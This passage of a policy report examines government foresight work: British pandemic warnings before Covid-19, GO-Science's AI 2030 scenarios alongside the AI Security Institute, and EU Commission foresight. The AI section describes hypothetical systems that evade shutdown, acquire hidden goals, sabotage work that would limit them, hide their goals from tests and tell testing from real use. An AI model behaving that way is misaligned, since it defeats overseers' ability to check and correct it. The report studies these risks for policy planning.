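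To find such risks, the panel advised departments to have outsiders regularly check their assumptions and models, to connect horizon scanning with research and intelligence, and to study near misses. It also advised the Cabinet Office to look for linked risks that could make each other worse, such as a long power cut during an epidemic.

The panel recommended making more use of independent experts and, where available, probabilistic analysis to estimate likelihood. Historical records are a poor guide to rare events. If a disaster had a 3% chance of happening each year, the probability of a century without one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so its absence from 100 years of records can't rule out even a fairly high risk. Experts can narrow the range of plausible probabilities by reasoning about causes. For example, a volcanologist can use ash layers that are thousands of years old. It also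 helps to ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess, so that ministers have some idea of how much is unknown.

The panel wanted departments to base their policies and emergency plans on risk analysis and to support them with a communication strategy. Communication matters because a minister who hears only that an event is "unlikely" may drop it from the agenda without learning how bad it would be.

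The clearest changes to the national risk assessment came at about the same time. The 2012 public register included volcanic eruptions and severe space weather, which can damage power grids and satellites. The review may have helped, but the additions also followed the Icelandic eruptions that Ord mentions and work by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. In 2011 the committee had examined both dangers and pressed for more scientific input into the assessment. Any of the three could have been enough to prompt the additions. Outsiders cannot see whether drafts of the confidential assessment cite the review.

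Later versions didn't always follow the panel's approach. By 2019 officials were assessing risks over two years instead of five, as they had earlier. An event with a 1% annual chance has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years but a 2% chance within two, so a shorter period makes rare risks look even less urgent.

The 2017 register also shows that the approach had little effect on how new diseases were assessed. It estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, but that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100. The second figure looks like an extrapolation from recent outbreaks. SARS had killed nobody in Britain, and the largest outbreak of the related disease MERS outside the Middle East had killed 38 people, in South Korea in 2015. The Blackett panel had wanted outsiders to challenge this kind of assumption, and the infectious diseases team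 had pointed out in 2006 that HIV and BSE, the cattle disease, had both been surprises.

### The two warnings against the four tests

Decision-makers at least received both pieces of work. The Foresight unit's parent office sent a paper on the infectious diseases findings to the officials' group on pandemic influenza, which served a committee of ministers. The Blackett review went to the Cabinet Office, which ran the national risk assessment and had asked for the advice.

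Policy documents cited the infectious diseases project, and the Technology Strategy Board's programme did so most clearly. The project also changed two research funding decisions. The Blackett review may have contributed to new entries in the risk register, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the eruptions.

Neither piece of work can be shown to have contributed to the useful capacity that Britain did have in 2020, which included modellers, expert laboratories and a stockpile of protective equipment intended for influenza.

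### Why the warnings did not produce capacity

One common explanation is that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its 2011 strategy was about influenza and said that trying to halt the spread of a new influenza virus would waste public health resources. Officials who believed this had little reason to plan for mass testing and contact tracing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, criticised the reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. It also found that scientific advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, that groupthink weakened their advice, and that ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not challenge it enough.

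Officials had not overlooked coronaviruses altogether. In 2016 they held Exercise Alice, on a MERS outbreak. Foresight's 2006 project had used SARS as an example and asked for policies that could cope with unexpected diseases. Foresight was not to blame for the narrow pandemic plan, though its staff may have missed a chance to widen it. According to Foresight, the paper for the influenza group recommended better international surveillance, partnerships with poorer countries, new detection systems and more interdisciplinary work. None of these recommendations set a target for how many people Britain should be able to test.

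Swine flu may also have been falsely reassuring. The Government Office for Science review suggested that coordinated monitoring and control had perhaps made new diseases less likely to grow into epidemics or pandemics, and cited swine flu as an example. But swine flu did become a pandemic in 2009, and it did less damage than feared mainly because the virus was mild in most patients.

A second explanation is that no department was clearly responsible for acting on the finding. Defra sponsored the project, and a Defra minister wrote its preface. Defra had authority over animal and plant laboratories and soon paid for a tool they could use. Expanding tests for people was up to the health department and its agencies, and the health department had promised only to consider the findings. The Health Protection Agency had promised more, including to keep developing tests for use near the patient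 and to explore adapting its methods for detecting bioterrorism to ordinary infections. Neither promise dealt with how many people it could test. Brownlie wrote of "a mismatch between influence and ownership", since Foresight could neither make policy nor fund it.

*Futures and Foresight* (2009), a briefing by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, reported a common criticism that futures work often had no mechanism linking it back to policy. It cited National School of Government research that found even high-quality work was unlikely to be implemented without support from ministers and senior officials. Many departments had also "tempered" their scenarios before showing them to boards and ministers.

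Lack of money is a weaker explanation. Budgets tightened after the financial crisis, and Brownlie worried about funding for Britain's high-security laboratories, but the government still spent large sums on influenza. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the health department had spent £560 million on antiviral drugs since 2006, about ten times the highest cost estimate for the diagnostics programme. Spare testing capacity would have needed a place in the existing plan and someone responsible for it, as the antiviral stockpile had.

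The last explanation is that the warning was too general to act on. A health official who read the 2006 summary would have learned that a new disease was likely to come from animals, that it might spread fast and that better tests would help, but not how many tests Britain should be able to run, how soon, or which laboratories should provide them. A study that included potato blight, HIV and sleeping sickness could hardly have covered one response to one kind of disease in such detail. Its breadth helped the project bring experts together but made it harder for any one department to see what it should do.

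South Korea drew a specific lesson from its 2015 MERS outbreak and created a procedure for quickly approving new tests in an emergency. In early 2020 it used this procedure to get private laboratories testing within weeks. Like Singapore, which built infectious-disease wards after SARS, it had learned from an outbreak at home, so the comparison with the UK is better evidence about experience than about foresight. But it shows that a country could prepare to expand testing before Covid-19 without predicting the virus.

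The lack of an owner and the generality of the advice probably explain most of the gap, and each made the other worse. If the health department had sponsored the 2006 project, its officials might have pressed the team for numbers. If the report had contained numbers, somebody in Parliament could have asked the department every year whether it had met them. The narrow focus on influenza then removed the most obvious occasion for asking. This account is hard to prove, because nobody knows what the health department would have done with a better report. Internal papers from 2006 to 2011 would help. If they showed that officials rejected a reserve of testing capacity because of cost, the shortage of money would be a stronger explanation than it now appears.

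## UK scenarios for AI and the AI Security Institute

No one in the health department was responsible for acting on GO-Science's 2006 warning about new diseases. On artificial intelligence, two British government bodies have worked since 2023 on the possibility that very capable AI will help people do mass harm or will escape human control. GO-Science's foresight unit writes scenarios of how AI may develop, and the AI Security Institute tests the models that companies build. The Institute grew out of a 2023 taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Comparing the two bodies gives some idea of which kind of work changes decisions.

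### The paper for the Bletchley Park summit

In late October 2023, a week before governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety, the UK government released a three-part discussion paper. According to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one part covered current capabilities and risks, and another used intelligence assessments of threats up to 2025. GO-Science wrote the third, on what might happen by 2030.

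The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted more than 50 experts between April and September for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. GO-Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models that were misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), misused or poorly controlled. Many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, because AI systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Experts' estimates of when AI might match general human ability ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would.

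A range like that is of little use to a minister. GO-Science wrote that monitoring was hard because outsiders had no access to models in development, companies disclosed little about their training data, experts disagreed about how to measure progress, and tools for evaluating models were limited. It added that agreed measures of dangerous characteristics did not yet exist and would be helpful.

The AI Security Institute notes on its website that world leaders and companies agreed at Bletchley on the importance of testing. In the chair's statement published by the UK government, participants noted that decisions on AI safety "must be underpinned by appropriate evidence". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the new testing institute the week before.

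GO-Science played only a small part in the Institute's creation, although it described a lack of measurement just as the government created a body to measure. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the Institute, was recruiting researchers while GO-Science was still interviewing experts. The taskforce's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 30 October, included a section on building an AI research team inside government. The GO-Science paper reached decision-makers and formed part of an official document, but at most it supported a decision that ministers were already making.

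### How GO-Science built the scenarios

The 2023 paper included five short scenarios. GO-Science published a fuller version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in April 2025, though it is dated January 2024. GO-Science acknowledged that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence. In June 2026 it replaced these scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it produced with DSIT and the AI Security Institute.

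For the first set, staff chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict. They gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They screened these in pairs, as RAHS analysts did with their option spaces. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. GO-Science wrote a narrative for each.

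For the 2026 set, GO-Science rewrote the evidence but changed the uncertainties only by separating the effect on jobs from the spread of AI, which brought the total to six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Four of the five scenarios revise earlier ones, so the 2023 vote still shapes the set.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
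|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what GO-Science thinks plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's. (They are also a little untidy. The narrative gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution, while an annex gives it a 2.)

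In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short. Businesses use AI widely but don't trust it with much, and defences mostly keep up with attacks. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download and modify have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Criminals strip out the safeguards, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

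In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker can do. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led to better safety techniques and shared standards among allies, people still check most of the work, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, firms replace staff, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

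The Take-Off scenario is the most relevant to a catastrophic-risk office. In it, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every mental task from 2029, because AI has begun to speed up AI research. The best system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure. It sabotages work that might limit it, and its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China.

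Of the five scenarios, the two in which AI keeps improving at roughly its current pace both score high for security (4 or 5), so a department that expects that pace to continue will test its plans against AI that mostly behaves as intended. Dangerous systems appear only in a scenario where progress has slowed or in Take-Off, which a sceptical official can easily dismiss as extreme. Because GO-Science gives no probabilities, the official can do so without disputing an estimate of how likely Take-Off is.

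### How departments are meant to use them

The scenarios leave out British government action so officials can add a policy and consider its effects. GO-Science recommends three exercises. Officials can backcast from the future Britain wants for AI. They can stress-test a policy, noting where it fails and who loses in each scenario, and look for changes that help in more than one. They can add shocks, such as a policy that fails or a trend that stops.

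Suppose the transport department plans to let AI schedule rail maintenance, with an engineer approving every decision. In Slow Burn, the engineer has time to check, and the plan works. In Transformation Economy, the railway has cut most of its engineers, and those left override the system less and less, so they approve nearly everything. In Take-Off, the system may be hiding what it does, so approval may not protect anyone. The department might keep the plan but have engineers schedule some weeks by hand, which would preserve their skills and give them something to compare the AI's work with.

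The only actual use of the scenarios that GO-Science describes in detail is by the Department of Health and Social Care. Its staff assumed high AI capability and kept four of the other uncertainties, redefining them for health and care. They extended three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, further into the future and compared their effects on patients, staff and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, analysed the transcripts and refined the scenarios.

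The work was careful, but it left out the two scenarios in which AI progress slows. The department could therefore learn how its strategy would cope with very powerful AI, but not whether the strategy would waste money if AI fell short of expectations. GO-Science reports that the work produced better scenarios but doesn't name a health policy that changed because of them.

GO-Science does not name any plan that a department changed because of its scenarios. It writes that departments have used the 2023 set widely to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". Staff from twelve departments attended workshops for the 2026 set, so officials have certainly read the work. But the claim of wide use is GO-Science's own, and demand for workshops doesn't show that anyone revised a plan afterwards. The 2026 set is only a few months old, which is too soon to expect much, but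 departments have had longer to use the 2023 set.

### What the Institute does differently

The AI Security Institute employs machine-learning researchers and specialists in fields such as biology and computer security. Several AI companies let it test models before release, access that GO-Science lacked in 2023. It also publishes measured results, including a 2025 report on trends in frontier AI that GO-Science used as a source for its 2026 scenarios. The report found that models completed apprentice-level cyber security tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

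GO-Science uses a 2026 result from METR, an American non-profit that does similar testing. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. GO-Science reports that this rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. An annex to the same report cites a doubling time of about seven months, from work published in 2025. At that rate, 4 minutes would have become only about 40 over the same period. GO-Science rightly cautions that success half the time on software tasks doesn't mean equal independence in messier work. Still, the gap between the two rates shows how quickly a scenario writer's evidence can go out of date.

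The Institute's tests have also changed decisions, though the clearest examples are decisions by companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. This is good evidence because OpenAI made the changes and volunteered the information, although it also benefits from appearing to cooperate.

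GO-Science cites Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to strengthen its safeguards as a case of AI systems "having been found" to increase the risk of severe misuse substantially. Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that its new model had crossed the capability threshold requiring stronger safeguards, and it acted as a precaution. GO-Science had reached much the same conclusion about existential risk in 2023, that the evidence could not exclude it. But Anthropic's uncertainty led to action, because it owned the model and had written down beforehand which level of capability would require which safeguards.

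The Institute can't require a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and it can't fine anyone. Companies decide what to share and when. If the Institute finds something alarming, it depends on the company or on ministers to act, much as GO-Science depends on departments.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and AI adoption across the public sector. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes a new AI Taskforce and is separate from the Cabinet Office's operational services. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, leads the new office, according to Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026).

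The taskforce will lead the government's AI strategy, with support from a prime ministerial adviser. The government said the taskforce's purpose was to use AI to support growth, prosperity and public services, and that moving the Institute served the same purpose. It did not mention catastrophic risk. The Institute is now closer to the prime minister, but in a part of government whose stated aim is to spread AI faster. The move may help if the Institute's findings reach the people who set strategy, but it may do harm if those people see a bad test result as an obstacle.

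The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that he works across the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In the same article, Ian Hogarth, who chairs the Institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Such departures matter more for the Institute than for most offices because its researchers could earn far more at the companies they test. The Institute for Government conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to exert influence, but complained that it "had finally got through the trauma" of its creation only to start again. According to Verdict, supporters of the change think science will do better in budget negotiations inside a larger department.

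GO-Science was part of DSIT, and in July the government did not say where GO-Science would go. The science and innovation portfolio went to the new business department, so that is GO-Science's most likely destination. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *What does the new Government mean for R&D?* reported just after the announcement that the campaign was still waiting for details of where the parts of DSIT had gone.

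GO-Science's formal access to ministers doesn't depend on which department it belongs to. The chief scientific adviser's job is to give independent advice to the prime minister and members of the cabinet, according to GO-Science's *Professor Dame Angela McLean takes up role of Government Chief Scientific Adviser* (2023). GO-Science also provides the secretariat for the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister. The July announcement didn't change either arrangement.

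Its informal position has probably weakened, at least on AI. DSIT was a partner in the new scenarios and ceased to exist about five weeks after they were published. Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former chief scientific adviser, and Liz Kendall, the science secretary, both left the government, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026). A prime minister with an AI adviser, a taskforce and a testing institute nearby has less need to ask a foresight unit what AI might do.

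### Whether measurement alone changed decisions

On the public record, companies have changed safeguards after tests, but nobody has named a policy that changed because of GO-Science's AI scenarios. Test results are also easier to act on. A company that learns a particular safeguard fails can repair it the same week, while a department that has considered the Take-Off scenario must first work out what, if anything, to do differently.

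But the British government's largest decision about AI risk was to create the Institute. Ministers did so, and funded its tests, because of arguments about what future models might do, before the Institute had measured anything. This shows that thinking about the future can change decisions, although GO-Science supplied little of the thinking behind this one.

Scenarios can also help officials consider whether a government has relied too much on tests, which more testing can't settle. GO-Science asks officials to imagine that the checks agreed between government and leading AI companies fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in every use. The 2023 paper raised the possibility that future models could tell whether they were being tested or in real use, and in Take-Off the leading system hides its goals so well that every fix appears to work. A government in that position would have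 no reason to doubt its reassuring test results.

The Institute could usefully stress-test its own arrangements. In the Take-Off scenario, a partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems. Britain, as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gets limited access several months after the Americans. The Institute could then no longer test the most dangerous models before anyone used them, and it would have no legal power to insist. Evaluating current models would not reveal this weakness, and Britain could negotiate an agreement with Washington more easily before the companies became part of the state. The Institute is well placed to run the exercise because one of its staff worked on the scenarios.

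Scenarios may also suggest new tests, though here existing tests seem mostly to have shaped the scenarios. GO-Science cites 2024 research on testing models for sabotage and scheming, so researchers were already looking for hidden goals when its staff wrote Take-Off.

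## Strategic foresight in the European Commission

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has tried to make foresight harder to ignore by writing it into official procedure, whereas a British department can ignore GO-Science's scenarios without breaking any rule. Since 2021, officials have been expected under the Commission's rules to consider long-term change when they prepare an impact assessment, which compares the options for a proposed law. In most years, the Commission also publishes a Strategic Foresight Report, which it hopes will influence its own priorities.

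Much of the best evidence on the results of the Commission's strategic foresight comes from the European Parliament's research service. Parliament amends and votes on the Commission's proposals, so its researchers have no reason to flatter the Commission and may have reason to criticize it.

### Who does the work

The European Commission divides foresight between two bodies, rather than having a single unit like CSF. The Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's departments (directorates-general) for the president, oversees foresight across the Commission. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the in-house science service, supplies the methods and much of the research. In 2018 the JRC set up a Competence Centre on Foresight, which keeps a public library of methods and helps departments use them.

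The Commission separates foresight from planning, whereas in Singapore one director holds both jobs. The separation gives the Commission's foresight specialists more distance from daily politics, but a JRC scenario has to pass through another department before it can influence the Commission's plans. A Strategic Foresight Network links all the directorates-general. The Commission says the network "ensures long-term policy coordination" between them, which is a strong claim, since each department still drafts its own proposals.

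In Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission, from 2019 to 2024, a vice-president was in charge of foresight. Responsibility now belongs to a lower-ranking member, the commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport. That portfolio suits a subject concerned with future generations, but a different commissioner, Hadja Lahbib, handles preparedness and crisis management. One commissioner's staff would normally have to pass a foresight finding about a possible disaster to the other's before anyone acted on it.

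The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) connects the Commission's foresight staff with those of other EU institutions. Its members publish horizon scans and papers. Every five years, before new leaders take office, they also publish a report on global trends. The timing is sensible, because the British projects on flooding and obesity did best when they came just before a strategy. Each member state designates a "Minister for the Future". These ministers meet informally at least once a year, and senior national officials meet at least twice. The meetings let governments exchange information, but don't commit anyone to spend money or change a plan.

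### The Strategic Foresight Report

The Commission published its first strategic foresight report in September 2020, drawing early lessons from Covid-19. It has published one every year since except 2024, when Europe held elections (Damen, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

| Year | Main subject |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Resilience after Covid-19 |
| 2021 | The EU's capacity and freedom to act, towards 2050 |
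| 2022 | Combining the green and digital transitions |
| 2023 | Sustainability, wellbeing and "open strategic autonomy" |
| 2025 | "Resilience 2.0", to 2040 and beyond |

The 2021, 2022 and 2023 reports each listed ten areas for action. Thirty areas in three years is a lot to follow up, and the areas were much vaguer than the best entries in the British action plans, which named a laboratory, a funder and a product.

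In 2020 the Commission said, in answers published by EUbusiness, that future reports would inform the president's annual State of the Union address, the yearly work programme and longer-term planning. The Joint Research Centre now writes that the reports inform work programmes and multi-annual planning. Neither source gives an example of a work programme item that came from a report. Officials have surely read the reports, since many departments helped to write them, but that satisfies the first test only weakly. Stronger evidence would be a commissioner using a report they had no part in.

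The best argument for a wider effect concerns industrial policy. *Strategic foresight as a beacon for the new EU industrial policy* (2024), an article in the European Law Journal, credits foresight with helping to bring "resilience" and "open strategic autonomy" into the EU's industrial strategy. Open strategic autonomy means staying open to trade while depending less on foreign suppliers for essential goods. The influence came partly through the reports and partly through new groups inside and outside the Commission. This would be influence on how officials think, which GO-Science also claims for its work. In the Commission's case, the changed vocabulary at least appears in public documents.

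But the vocabulary had other sources. The Commission was already using "open strategic autonomy" when it opened a review of trade policy in June 2020, three months before the first foresight report. Governments had seen the danger of relying on distant suppliers in that spring's shortages of masks and medicines, and they saw the same danger with gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The reports may have helped to spread the idea between departments, but the EU probably would not have ignored its supply chains without them.

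The 2025 report, the first of von der Leyen's second Commission, returned to resilience. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, unions and other groups and advises the EU's institutions, thought the analysis followed current political trajectories too closely to be of much use for long-term preparedness. In its opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, the EESC wanted future reports to deal with radical disruptions and to test strategies against several divergent scenarios, with a transparent method.

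The Committee has an interest of its own, since it considers itself uniquely placed to detect weak signals and wants a permanent channel into the Commission's foresight work, which the EESC also recommends. Its main criticism is still fair. Damen observes that the reports are meant to examine both the future and the EU's present priorities. The Commission also adopts each report as its official position, so publishing a scenario in which one of its flagship policies fails would be embarrassing. Singapore's planners avoid that embarrassment by keeping their scenarios private, which means they forgo outside criticism. The Commission receives outside criticism because it publishes its scenarios, but it probably softens them first.

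The Commission seems to have expected some of this. It presented the 2025 report as transitional, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to be proactive and anticipate crises* (2025), and promised that from 2026 an annual report would analyse major trends. At the start of December 2026, its website still listed the 2025 report as the latest.

### Foresight in impact assessments

The other route into policy is the Better Regulation agenda, the Commission's internal rules for preparing and reviewing laws. The department responsible for a proposal first describes the problem and how it would develop without new EU action. It then sets objectives, lists options and estimates their economic, social and environmental effects. The draft analysis goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an oversight panel that reviews its quality. The department revises the analysis, and the Commission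 publishes it with the proposed law.

The 2021 reform added foresight to these steps. The Board had been looking at it since 2020, and the Commission's toolbox for officials now has a chapter on it. Officials should define the problem using megatrends, long-term forces already visible today, such as ageing or climate change. They can then stress-test each option against scenarios.

Megatrends are useful in drafting most laws. A pension rule, for example, should take ageing into account. They are less suitable for catastrophic risks, because a force has to be visible already to count as a megatrend, and a new pandemic or a nuclear war isn't. Peter Ho saw the same weakness in Singapore's scenarios. Well-chosen scenarios could still help, but they take more work than a list of trends. The European Institute of Public Administration, which trains officials, teaches a three-hour megatrends workshop,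 and its slides describe the impact assessment tool as a way to "futureproof policies". Three hours is enough time to notice that a law ignores ageing, but not to build scenarios for that law.

The main evidence on how far officials have taken up the tool is a briefing for the Parliament's research service. Anghel (2024) analysed 63 impact assessments from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare practice before and after the Commission added foresight to its toolbox. The number with some foresight content rose, but departments differed widely in which methods they chose, how clearly they explained them and how consistently they applied them. Only nine of the 63 drew on a dedicated foresight study. The JRC did most of these studies, and outside contractors did two.

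The Commission published 203 impact assessments between December 2019 and November 2024, a slightly longer period than Anghel's sample covers. Unless other dedicated studies fell outside that sample, those nine amount to fewer than one assessment in twenty. A dedicated study doesn't guarantee influence, and an official may think carefully about the future without commissioning one. Anghel notes that these studies need time and resources, and recommends them only where foresight would add something to the subject.

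In its report for 2022, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that 18 of the assessments it had reviewed dealt with foresight adequately. But Anghel reports that the Board, in its opinions, asked for foresight to be used consistently throughout the study, including in the sections that define the problem and set out the policy options. This suggests that some departments were leaving foresight out of the parts of the study where it could affect the law.

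Academic researchers have found that officials often commission foresight as a one-off exercise when they are setting an agenda or first formulating a policy, and seldom return to it when they evaluate the law. The Commission's toolbox reflects this, with detailed questions for impact assessments and much less for evaluations. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025) found in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* that departments increasingly evaluate an old law while they are already assessing its replacement. An evaluation is an easy opportunity to check which of the old law's assumptions about the future turned out wrong, but when the two overlap, the findings may come too late to influence the new design.

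### How to recognise a changed option

A published impact assessment shows only the options that remained after drafting. If foresight led officials to drop or rewrite an option, the earlier version is usually lost, so it is hard to show that foresight changed a particular law. A hypothetical case makes it easier to see the difference between foresight that influences decisions and foresight that doesn't.

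The EU helps to pay for fruit, vegetables and milk in schools, and the Institute's training slides use this scheme as an example. In an imaginary version with a budget of €100 million a year, two countries each have a million pupils and receive €50 million. Officials revising the scheme are considering whether to simplify the paperwork, raise the budget or require more local produce. All three options keep the national shares fixed.

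In a foresight workshop on ageing, a participant points out that by 2040 the first country will probably have 700,000 pupils and the second 1.1 million. With fixed shares, the first would then receive about €71 per pupil and the second about €45. In response, the officials change the option by adding a rule that recalculates the shares every few years, which would give both countries about €56 per pupil.

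Now suppose the same officials hold no workshop. A week before the draft goes to the Board, someone adds an accurate page on megatrends, covering Europe's ageing population, climate change and shifting diets. The shares stay fixed, and the table comparing the options doesn't change. An editor could delete the page without having to change anything else in the study. This deletion test is crude, but for many real assessments it would quickly show whether foresight affected the analysis.

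The reform of EU customs is a plausible example of useful foresight. In 2020 the JRC published a foresight study, done with the Commission's customs department, whose participants wanted the EU's national customs services to be fully united by 2040. In May 2023 the Commission proposed a new EU customs authority and a shared data hub, with an impact assessment. The authority fits the participants' vision closely. However, outside experts appointed by the Commission had recommended a customs agency in 2022, and the growth of online shopping had already overloaded customs offices with small parcels. The foresight study may have prepared officials to accept the idea, much as Britain's flooding project made coastal realignment acceptable. Proving a stronger influence would require knowing when the authority first appeared in the department's early lists of options.

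Researchers could look for better cases in the published files. Anglmayer and colleagues found that most assessments include an annex describing how the department responded to the Board's comments. If the Board criticised the foresight in a draft, the annex should show whether the department changed an option or merely added a paragraph. This work would involve reading a great many annexes but would not require access to confidential papers.

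Foresight is more likely to be decorative when the options were never real alternatives. Anglmayer and colleagues judged that a third of the 143 assessments they reviewed didn't fully present realistic alternatives, down from about half in the previous parliamentary term. They also judged that in some cases officials had built the options around each other. If every option is a variant of the one the department already prefers, testing them against four scenarios will produce much the same ranking each time.

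### Whether the requirement builds a habit

The argument for the Commission's procedural rule is that it works without a champion. RAHS and CSF depended heavily on Peter Ho, and GO-Science's projects depended on finding a department that wanted them. A rule also applies to departments that have never shown interest in foresight, and with each new law more officials learn to ask how a policy would perform in a different future. The JRC provides training, the foresight network passes on experience, and the Board checks the results. After ten years, even officials who have never met a foresight specialist might ask that question.

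There is some evidence for the first part of this argument. The 2021 reform introduced several requirements, and Anglmayer and colleagues checked how quickly officials complied with some of them. About half of the assessments in 2022 considered the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and from 2023 all of them did. By the third quarter of 2022, officials were applying the "one in, one out" rule, which offsets new administrative burdens by removing old ones, in nearly every assessment. So a Commission rule can change what officials write within two years.

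It changed their analysis less. The reviewers found that departments applied "one in, one out" in varied ways and didn't explain their methods clearly. Officials were also supposed to consider the interests of developing countries, but only about 11% of assessments since the reform explicitly mentioned them, and the analysis often looked superficial. Critics of the foresight requirement expect the same result, with some paragraphs about the future added to each study and no change to the decision. The uneven practice that Anghel found suggests they are at least partly right.

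Overall quality did improve, with the reviewers' average score on a scale from 1 to 5 rising from 3.3 in 2020 and 2021 to 3.8 in 2023. The average for 2024 was 3.5, but they reviewed only six assessments from that year. The improvement can't be attributed to foresight, because the reform changed many things at once and the Board had begun to coach departments informally. The coaching may matter more than the rule. Assessments that fully took up the Board's comments averaged 3.7, against 3.3 for those that did so partly, although competent departments may simply be better at responding to comments.

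Political interest also seems to matter. The analysis of effects on small businesses and competitiveness had long been weak but improved from 2023, which Anglmayer and colleagues connect with the Commission's renewed concern for growth. Officials already had instructions on both subjects, so instructions alone had not been enough. If foresight follows the same pattern, departments will do it properly when the president or a powerful commissioner asks about it, and it will again depend on champions, which the rule was supposed to end.

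The clearest sign that foresight has become a habit would be departments doing it when no rule requires it. Some departments do run their own projects, often with the JRC. The environment department has a system for spotting emerging environmental issues, and other projects have looked at the future of fishing and at how new technologies may affect internal security. But the environmental system predates the 2021 reform, so the rule can't have caused it. As with Singapore's futures units, the departments that took up foresight may be the ones already inclined to plan ahead. In *What is the role of foresight in impact assessment?*, Radaelli and Taffoni (2022), two scholars of regulation, make the related point that foresight and impact assessment uncontroversially go well together, but that the practical side is less obvious.

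The rule also has gaps where a catastrophic-risk office would most need it. An impact assessment accompanies a proposed law, so the rule doesn't cover dangers on which nobody is proposing a law. The Commission can also skip the assessment when events move fast. In 2022 it proposed the Chips Act, to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign semiconductors, without one because it considered the matter urgent. The Commission had been warning about supply shocks in its foresight reports, yet it proposed one of the main laws on the subject without using its procedure for testing laws against possible futures. And because the requirement is an internal rule, unlike the legal duties to look ahead in New Zealand and Finland, the Commission can relax it whenever it likes.

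The current Commission wants simpler rules and less paperwork, which adds to the pressure to keep impact assessments short. The Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC, 2025), a Brussels organisation that works on EU policy, proposes a compromise in which officials writing an assessment would follow a light procedure, while specialists did the demanding analysis in the background. The specialists would study how important risks might affect people's fundamental rights in the future, and officials working on a particular law would draw on the results.

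A background study by specialists seems a better use of scarce skills than asking every drafting team to invent its own scenarios quickly. It would also let the specialists examine rare disasters, which no single law would justify studying. However, officials might cite the study without reading it. The Board could reduce that risk by asking each department, for example, which option performs worst in the most hostile scenario and what the department would do about it.

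### The Preparedness Union Strategy

In March 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the *European Preparedness Union Strategy*, a plan to prepare Europe for war, pandemics, disasters and other crises. It builds on a report by Sauli Niinistö, the former president of Finland. The strategy covers all hazards together and involves every part of government as well as companies and citizens.

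According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2025)130* (2025), EU crisis management was mostly reactive, partly because of "insufficient use of strategic foresight, anticipation, and early warning tools". The EU also lacked an integrated assessment of risks, threats and how one could set off another. The Commission wrote this nearly five years after its first foresight report, on resilience. It also calls itself one of the world's leading public administrations in the use of foresight. Both assessments could be true if the Commission does a great deal of foresight but its crisis managers use little of it.

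The admission deserves some weight because it is mostly against the Commission's interest. But the Commission was also proposing new EU powers and tools, which gave it a reason to describe the existing arrangements as inadequate.

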